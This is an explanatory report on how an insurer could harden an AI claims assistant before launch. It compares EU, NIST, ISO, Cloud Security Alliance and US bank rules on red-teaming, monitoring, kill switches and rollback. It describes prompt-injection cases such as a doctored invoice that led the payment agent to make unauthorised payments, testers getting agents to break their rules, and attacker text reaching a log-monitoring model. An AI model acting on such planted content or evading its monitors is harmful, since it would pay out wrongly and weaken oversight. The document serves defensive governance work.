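The AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the company is established, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. A British insurer that sold policies in Ireland would therefore have to check whether the Act applies to it.

Most of the duties that concern the five controls apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are parts of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. An assistant that handles household claims is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the insurer also used it to price health policies.

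The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Every deployer must already support AI literacy among its staff, whatever the risk. The Omnibus weakened this requirement, so a company does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training the duty analysts who operate the kill switch presumably counts towards it.

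For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The deployer's duties in the table below come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, except the one on changes, which comes from Article 25.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
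|---|---|---|
| Oversight and stopping | Design the system so that a person can override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Robustness | Make the system suitably accurate and resistant to errors and attacks, including data poisoning | Follow the instructions, and check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
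| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Monitor its operation, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if necessary |
| Change | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Take on the provider's duties if it makes such a modification itself |

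The duty to suspend is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to have a kill switch. A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. But Article 26 sets no limit in minutes or hours for stopping the system, and it doesn't require a drill or a fallback service. A company whose agent kept working for an hour after someone pressed the switch might still be able to argue that it had complied.

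Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so an insurer covered by those rules would not need a separate procedure. The rule on logs could conflict with the insurer's plan to delete the text of conversations after 30 days. If the system's automatic logs contained that text, the insurer would have to keep it for six months unless data protection law required otherwise. It could avoid the conflict by recording only the keyed fingerprint of each message in those logs.

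### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

The deployer then has to ensure that the whole system meets the Act's technical requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, lists this as the first provider duty. A company that buys a general office chatbot and starts using it to rank job applicants might not expect this.

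A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A provider can therefore include expected changes, such as a nightly refresh of the retrieval index, in the original assessment. Adding a tool that moves money is more likely to require a new assessment.

The insurer would be the provider of the system from the start, because it built the assistant and runs it under its own name. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of that model. Companies that build on a hosted model can easily miss that they are providers if they think of themselves only as deployers.

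Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the new obligations unless their design changes significantly, in which case the provider must comply in full. The explanatory recital does not make clear whether replacing the main model counts as a significant change. To keep the exemption, a company might put off an update that would make its system safer, although a company using a hosted model can delay only until the supplier retires the old version.

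### Rules for model developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it doesn't require an insurer to red-team an assistant built on one of those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise impose safety duties on developers of frontier models but not on the companies that use them.

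The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding. The six technology companies that signed it promised internal controls and outside auditors, but it gives deployers no right to see the results. The proposed American kill-switch laws also target developers.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

The Generative AI Profile from NIST is voluntary and applies to developers and deployers alike, though not every suggestion suits both. NIST published it in July 2024, and NIST still listed that version in December 2025. Much of it concerns the labelling and tracing of AI-made content, which matters little to the claims assistant, but it also recommends most of the work that the insurer has done:

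- Red-teaming: test regularly with adversarial methods, and run role-playing exercises to find unexpected failures.
- Third-party components: record the underlying models and their versions, check suppliers against incident and vulnerability databases, and seek a contractual right to evaluate their processes.
- Deactivation: have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and make sure that someone can deactivate it when necessary.
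- Change: reassess a third-party model after fine-tuning it, and test fallback arrangements, which may include manual work.

NIST also suggests rehearsing the response to a supplier's incident and reviewing contracts for terms that allow arbitrary termination. This advice would have helped Cursor's customers. The profile gives little detail on how to do any of this. It recommends that companies be able to deactivate a system but doesn't explain how to handle queued jobs or access tokens.

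NIST's control overlays are supposed to fill in such details. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could, for example, set a maximum lifetime for their credentials.

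On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term also covers ordinary AI, so a program that screens job applications is now called "Predictive SI". NIST did not alter older documents, so a search for federal guidance could miss some of it unless it includes both terms.

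NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers. So far, the project page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems from January 2026. The insurer would need the overlays for generative assistants and single agents, and NIST has published neither.

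### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists more specific controls for matters such as testing, event logs and suppliers. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

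The standard describes how to manage AI but doesn't specify how well a system must perform. Two insurers could both hold the certificate even if attacks succeed ten times as often against one insurer's assistant as against the other's. The certificate may cover only one department or product, so a buyer should also check its scope.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a more detailed matrix of AI controls in 18 domains, with a separate set of instructions for each role. The insurer would need two of these sets. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells companies that buy AI services to review their suppliers' independent assessments, follow up on critical findings and check that the fixes address their own risks. A supplier might, for instance, fix a flaw in its web interface but not in the programming interface that the insurer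 uses.

The insurer also builds an application. For companies that do, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, with adversarial testing where applicable. The assessors should not belong to the teams that develop or run the system. Many companies change their systems several times a year, so the assessment after each significant change is probably more useful than the yearly one.

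### US bank guidance

American bank supervisors now ask about nearly all of the five controls, though the insurer is not a bank. The main reference used to be 2011 guidance on "model risk", known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's number for the new guidance is SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

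The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points to a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should still guide its controls for excluded tools. A bank that uses an AI agent therefore still needs controls, but the guidance does not advise which ones.

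The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may consider whether a bank tests its controls, keeps enough records to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and can suspend a system or reverse harmful actions.

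Examiners had begun asking such questions before then. In June, unnamed sources said examiners were asking banks about kill switches, subcontractors and contingency plans (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, the questions included how banks limit, track and shut down autonomous agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

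A bank has good reason to prepare an answer even when no rule requires the control, because the examiner's opinion can affect its rating. Policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers may be weakening that pressure. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the agencies to withdraw those policies.

Contracts can be a weak point in these examinations because a supplier may switch the underlying model or add an agent after the contract is signed. The lawyer Alexander Boyd, cited in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, advises banks to consider clauses on notice of material changes, audit rights and liability for unauthorised actions.

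### The five controls compared

The table leaves out the April bank guidance, which does not cover generative AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, "required" means that a company needs the control to get a certificate, unless it justifies leaving the control out. In the last column, "recommended" means only that examiners may consider the control.

| Control | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST's profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cloud Security Alliance | OCC framework, November 2026 |
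|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Absent by name; the provider must make the system robust | Recommended | Absent by name; testing required | Recommended where applicable | Recommended as testing of controls |
| Supply-chain audit | Absent for deployers | Recommended | Required in general terms | Recommended | Recommended |
| Monitoring of access patterns | Monitoring of operation and logs required | Recommended in general terms | Monitoring of operation and logs required | Recommended in general terms | Recommended |
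| Kill switch | Required: the provider builds a stop, the deployer suspends use | Recommended | Absent | Recommended as incident response | Recommended |
| Change control and rollback | New assessment after a substantial modification; rollback absent | Reassessment and fallback recommended | Planned changes required; rollback absent | Reassessment recommended | Reversal of harmful actions recommended |

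The gap is widest for rollback. The AI Act would let a company release an update without keeping the old version, as long as the new one complied. The coverage of monitoring is also less specific than it looks in the table, because a company can monitor a system's operation without looking at access patterns. NIST's separate report on monitoring lists the problems in more detail but sets no requirements either.

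### Does compliance show that a control works?

An auditor could check the insurer's kill switch in three ways. She could read the procedure to confirm that it names a duty analyst, look at the dated and signed record of the last drill, or start a test agent, press the switch and wait. Only the third check would reveal that the payment tool keeps accepting the agent's access token for an hour after she presses the switch.

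An auditor can do the first two checks in an afternoon without touching the live system, and under most of the wording in these documents she could stop there. For example, a training certificate is evidence that the person overseeing a system has the "necessary competence", but it doesn't show whether that person would notice a wrong payment at 3 a.m.

Auditors also work from samples. If the insurer made 300 changes in a year and the auditor finds a proper approval for each of 25 chosen at random, about 11% of the changes could still lack one. An approval also shows only that someone agreed to the change. The update that led the insurer to pay for garden fences had a record, a test, an approval and a two-week canary release, so it would have passed an audit of the insurer's change control.

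Compliance work is still useful. The insurer could trace all 62 fence payments because its log recorded which version handled each request, and a company that keeps logs only because the law requires them gets the same benefit. The kill switch procedure also specifies who may press it, which is hard to decide during an incident.

Regulators also have a reason not to require a particular result, because companies could game it. If a law required an attack success rate below 1%, a company could hire weak attackers or count only first attempts. A requirement to run the test and publish its conditions would be harder to game, but not impossible, since the company would choose the testers.

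Some of the documents cover testing as well as paperwork. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests repeating an attack to confirm that a fix worked, and the OCC's examiners may look at whether a bank has verified its controls. The insurer could prepare for both by filing a recent measurement with each procedure. The kill switch procedure would include the time between pressing the button and the agent's last action, and the red-teaming procedure would include the latest attack success rate and the test conditions.

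## Staging the hardening work before and after launch

Some of the five controls depend on others, so the order in which the insurer builds them matters. The inventory comes first because testers can only attack the parts they know about. The insurer didn't know that its search tool relied on a model until it wrote its AI bill of materials. If the red team had finished before then, nobody would have tested that model.

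Logging and a working kill switch have to be ready before the first real user gets access, even in a small pilot. Nobody can reconstruct a missing log after a fraud, and a team should not have to start building a kill switch during an incident. Early logging also makes red-teaming more useful, because the attacks then test the alerts as well as the assistant. If testers copy 900 invented policies without triggering an alert, the insurer has to fix both the leak and the missing alert.

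On launch day there is no earlier version of the assistant to roll back to, so the only option is to stop it and have the claims handlers take over. The insurer should save the complete launch version that day and practice restoring it before the first update, which may come early if someone finds a security hole in a library.

Once the inventory exists, the supplier audit, logging and kill switch can proceed in parallel because different people work on them. Red-teaming and kill switch drills can also overlap if they use separate test copies, since a successful drill would cut off the testers. After launch, the build software updates the inventory with every build, drills take place every few months, and the red team tests each high-risk change.

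### A schedule for the claims assistant

The schedule below is invented, and a company with fewer staff might need twice as long.

| Weeks | Work | Owner | Output | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Inventory and harm list | Lead engineer | AI bill of materials; attack goals | A day of network traffic from the test copy shows no service missing from the list |
| 3–5 | Supplier audit | Security manager | Approved files and contracts | Installation stops after someone alters one byte of the classifier file |
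| 3–5 | Logging and alerts | Monitoring lead | Working log; alert rules | An analyst who did not see 10 test claims reconstructs all 10 from the log |
| 3–6 | Kill switch and fallback service | Operations manager | Stop button; web form for claims | In a drill, all payment credentials stop working within two minutes |
| 6–9 | Red-teaming, repair and retest | Red team leader | Findings; stored attacks | 300 varied attacks produce no payment outside the policy's cover |
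| 10 | Launch decision | Head of claims; the chief risk officer can refuse | Signed list of remaining risks | Every earlier criterion has passed or has a written exception |
| 11–12 | Pilot with 5% of customers | Head of claims | Review of every payment | No more than 4% of payments are wrong |
| Before the first update | Rollback rehearsal | Release engineer | Saved launch version | The test copy returns to it within 30 minutes and passes the stored attacks |

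Each criterion describes a result that the company could fail to achieve. "The company has a kill switch procedure" would be a poor criterion because writing a document is enough to meet it. The two-minute test is harder to pass. Even access tokens that last only five minutes would fail it because they can stay valid past the two-minute limit, so the payment tool has to check each token with the identity system.

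People also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Scale AI red-teams agents for other companies. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, it starts each project by listing around 15 categories of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. In a recent project for a professional services firm, its human testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time over a multi-turn task. With results like that, repairs and retests would take up most of the four weeks for red-teaming.

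A pilot needs an end date as well. A survey for Cequence, a company that sells protection for applications and AI agents, found that 31% of agent pilots had stalled indefinitely or ended without reaching production. Many had left working credentials behind. If the insurer drops the assistant after week 12, the operations manager still has to revoke its credentials and delete the customer data it copied.

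### Less work for a drafting tool, more for larger payments

The insurer might also want a tool that helps staff draft letters, and an agent that pays repair firms up to £20,000 per job. The same schedule would waste time on the letter tool and leave too much risk in the payment agent.

| Control | Drafting tool | Agent that pays repair firms |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One page: model, owner and data that staff may enter | Full bill of materials, including the suppliers' own suppliers |
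| Red-teaming | One afternoon by two colleagues | Internal team and an outside firm |
| Monitoring | Logins and spending | Every action, with a daily comparison against the bank's records |
| Kill switch | Revoke the tool's key | Stop button, circuit breaker and monthly drills |
| Change control | Pinned version and 20 sample letters | Shadow running, a month-long canary release and two approvers |
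| Human check | The employee reads each letter before sending it | A person approves every new bank account and every payment above £2,000 |
| Time before launch | About three days | About five months |

Much of the protection in both columns comes from the human check. If the repair agent makes a payment every two minutes and staff need 12 minutes to stop it, six payments could cost £120,000 without approval. Requiring approval above £2,000 would limit the agent's losses on its own in that time to £12,000, the same as for the claims assistant in the earlier example. The drafting tool's short procedure also depends on employees reading the letters.

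The risk class depends on what the system can do, so it has to change when those capabilities change. If someone connects the drafting tool to the email server so that it can send letters itself, three days of preparation are no longer enough.

### One finding in every control

After the red team's doctored invoice exposed the fault, the insurer fixed it by having the payment tool look up the cover itself. A later change could remove or bypass that check, so the insurer should also use the finding in its other controls.

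The original doctored invoice and its reworded version become regression cases. Before every high-risk update, the insurer runs each 20 times, along with 50 genuine invoices. The update passes if the tool refuses every payment on the doctored invoices and makes every payment on the genuine ones. The bill of materials records that build 212 of the payment connector contains the check.

The check's refusals are also useful for monitoring, because each one means the model attempted a payment it should have declined. If ordinary misreadings cause an average of 0.6 refusals a day and occur independently, three or more refusals in one day would happen by chance only about once in six weeks. Three refusals in a day is therefore a reasonable threshold for an alert.

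The stop trigger is stricter. Some wrong payments are ordinary errors, but the check should block any payment for a type of loss that the policy database lists as uncovered. If a handler finds one such payment, the check has failed, and the duty analyst turns off the payment tool.

The insurer also writes down that it will roll back to the old model if it sees twelve refusals in the first week after a model update, nearly three times the usual 4.2. A version floor keeps the payment connector at build 212 or later.

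### Controls that fail together

A company with several controls may assume that they fail independently. Under that assumption, if alerts, a circuit breaker and a daily sample of payments each miss a certain type of fraud 10% of the time, all three will miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose all three get their data from the same log, which stops recording payments 2% of the time. During those periods the circuit breaker sees no spending, the alerts stay quiet and the sample contains none of the missing payments. The chance that all three miss the fraud becomes

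0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

which is about 21 times higher. If the handlers draw their sample from the bank's records instead, the chance falls to

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.3%.

Moving one control to a separate source therefore removes most of the added risk. The insurer also needs an alarm that goes off when the log stops receiving entries, because a weekday afternoon with no payments is suspicious.

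A shared identity system can cause a worse failure. If it goes down, analysts may be unable to log in to the kill switch while the assistant continues to work with tokens it already has. A thief with one stolen administrator login might be able to approve a harmful update, silence the alerts and lock everyone else out. The insurer can keep an emergency login for the switch outside the main identity system, store the login's security key in a safe, and include the login in the drills.

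Suppliers are another shared point of failure. If the insurer's guardrail runs on the same model as the assistant, a doctored invoice that deceives the assistant is more likely to deceive the guardrail too. A second model that checks the logs for signs of trouble is also vulnerable, because an attacker's text can reach it through the logs. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, an AI safety evaluation company, told IT Brew that such monitors "can also become an attack surface", so the red team should test the monitor too.

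The insurer can find many of these links by switching off the log, the identity system and each supplier one at a time on the test copy, and recording which controls stop working.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains even if the system meets every criterion. Suppose the red team gets the system to make a false written promise of cover in 2 of 300 varied attempts. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 2.1%. The checks in the payment tool can't prevent such a promise, so someone has to decide whether the insurer can accept the remaining risk.

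The head of claims is the natural person to accept the risk, because her budget pays for the mistakes. She should sign a short record of the measured rate, the worst plausible loss, the reason for going ahead and the date her acceptance expires. An engineer shouldn't sign it, because he can't commit the company's money.

Many organisations have not settled who is responsible. Only 15% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey said that more than three-quarters of their AI agents had a defined owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* also describes confusion over who manages companies' AI applications.

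The head of claims has a conflict of interest, though, because the assistant saves her department money. If her team also sets the exit criteria, it can choose tests that the assistant already passes, hire weak testers or raise the two-minute limit to ten after a bad drill. The team could do all this without being dishonest, because people who have worked on a product for a year can easily persuade themselves that a failed test was unrealistic.

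The interviews by Ren and colleagues include examples of weak separation. Several organisations had the same people attack a system and work on its defence, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns. By contrast, an engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said the first results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure. The company couldn't lower those standards to meet its launch date because Apple had set them.

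The insurer can copy this arrangement by having its chief risk officer approve the criteria before testing starts. Anyone who wants to change one later must give a written reason and get her signature. She also has a bias, because people will blame her for a harmful launch but rarely for a late one. Conditional exceptions help. For example, if the credentials take three minutes to stop working instead of two, she could allow the launch with a £200 payment limit and give the engineers 30 days to fix the delay.

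### How many companies have these controls

Nobody seems to have measured how well these controls work across many companies. The available figures come from surveys in which people describe their own organisations, and many of the sponsors sell the controls that respondents say they lack.

The best independent data come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the British science ministry commissioned with the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the UK business population. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

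The 24% is hard to interpret because companies that are only considering AI have little to secure yet. Companies with such practices made up about 7.4% of all businesses (24% of 31%), while 21% had already adopted AI tools. Even if every company with practices was an adopter, only about 35% of adopters would have had any, and a one-page policy would count as a practice.

DSIT found that large companies (at least 250 employees) were better prepared in general. Of these, 76% had a formal plan for responding to cyber incidents, and 48% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Only 24% reviewed risks further along the supply chain, where a compromise like the one that reached LiteLLM through a security scanner would begin. These questions weren't specific to AI.

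The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), received survey answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds of which already used generative AI. Of all respondents, 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) puts the share at almost 70% among users of generative AI and reports little interest in autonomous agents for work with customers. Most uses were still proofs of concept, so an assistant that pays customers would have been unusual. Having a policy is also weak evidence that an insurer can stop its system.

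In a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional body that certifies auditors and security staff, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. In the European part of the poll, which asked how quickly the respondent's organisation could do it, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour.

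The poll counted individuals, and an auditor might not know about a switch that her colleagues test every month, so the 56% doesn't mean that over half of companies lack one. Still, 60 minutes isn't reassuring, because an agent that pays out £1,000 a minute would lose the insurer £60,000 in that time.

Most surveys about agents have a commercial sponsor, including four in the table. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted one for Cequence. Another is from WanAware, which sells monitoring software, and IT Brew reports its results without the sample size or question wording. Economist Enterprise (2026) ran its survey with support from Rubrik, a data security company. Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* covers a survey for Gravitee, which sells API management software.

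| Source | Sample | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Cequence | 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed; 33% gave agents only the access they needed |
| IT Brew | IT leaders | WanAware | Nine in ten said they could find rogue agents; 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes |
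| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 people in business worldwide | Rubrik | 90% said they deployed agents faster than security teams could evaluate or govern them |
| Beauceron Security | 750 IT executives and practitioners | Gravitee | More than half of agents were not actively monitored or secured |

TechInformed reports that 47% of the 202 respondents to the Cequence survey lacked an automated, central inventory of their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that about 32% said they could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes by automated means, nearly 55% needed hours and manual steps, and 8% would find it in a scheduled review. Even if the sample were random, the 32% figure would have a margin of error of about six points.

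Figures on rollback are scarcer. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* cites a report in which 88% of respondents said they couldn't roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems. The figure covers undoing actions, so it doesn't show how many companies keep an earlier model and prompt ready to restore.

Survey estimates of how often agents cause trouble vary widely. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of organisations reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. In another, 65% reported agent-related incidents. Economist Enterprise found that 98% had had a disruptive incident. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because "security incident" is a narrower category than "disruption". Companies with better monitoring also notice more incidents, so a high number may partly reflect good controls.

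The gap between 94% and 33% in the Cequence survey is more informative, since the same people gave both answers. Cequence has an interest in publicising that gap, and some respondents may believe their agents need broad access. Still, the gap is a good reason to doubt the nine in ten who told WanAware they could find a rogue agent. A drill would show whether a particular company can.

### Is a hardening phase the wrong idea?

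Critics can object that a separate hardening phase suits software that does not change after release. The claims assistant gets new policy documents every night, its supplier retires models, and attackers invent new methods. Approval at launch may be weak evidence that the system is secure three months later. A phase just before launch also encourages companies to treat red-teaming as what Ren and colleagues call "the last pass".

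Continuous work still needs a launch gate because it otherwise has no deadline for decisions. Without one, the insurer could spend a year improving its kill switch without choosing who may press it at night. Each week's delay would look harmless, while the assistant would already be paying real customers.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 67.8% of respondents to the Cequence survey had a deployment delayed or stopped by a security or governance review. The survey's report treats this as a sign that governance comes too late, but it could equally mean that the reviews forced companies to fix problems before customers encountered them. The figure doesn't show whether the reviewers were right, so it can't establish which explanation is correct.

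The launch gate is worth keeping, but its approval should have an expiry date because, as the critics say, it quickly goes out of date. The gate matters most before irreversible actions, such as the first real payment or the first access to customers' data. Earlier tests can run without one. The insurer's launch approval could lapse after six months, or sooner if a high-risk change reaches production without passing its own tests. The head of claims would then have to either renew it after reviewing the latest drill times and attack success rates, or turn off the payment tool.
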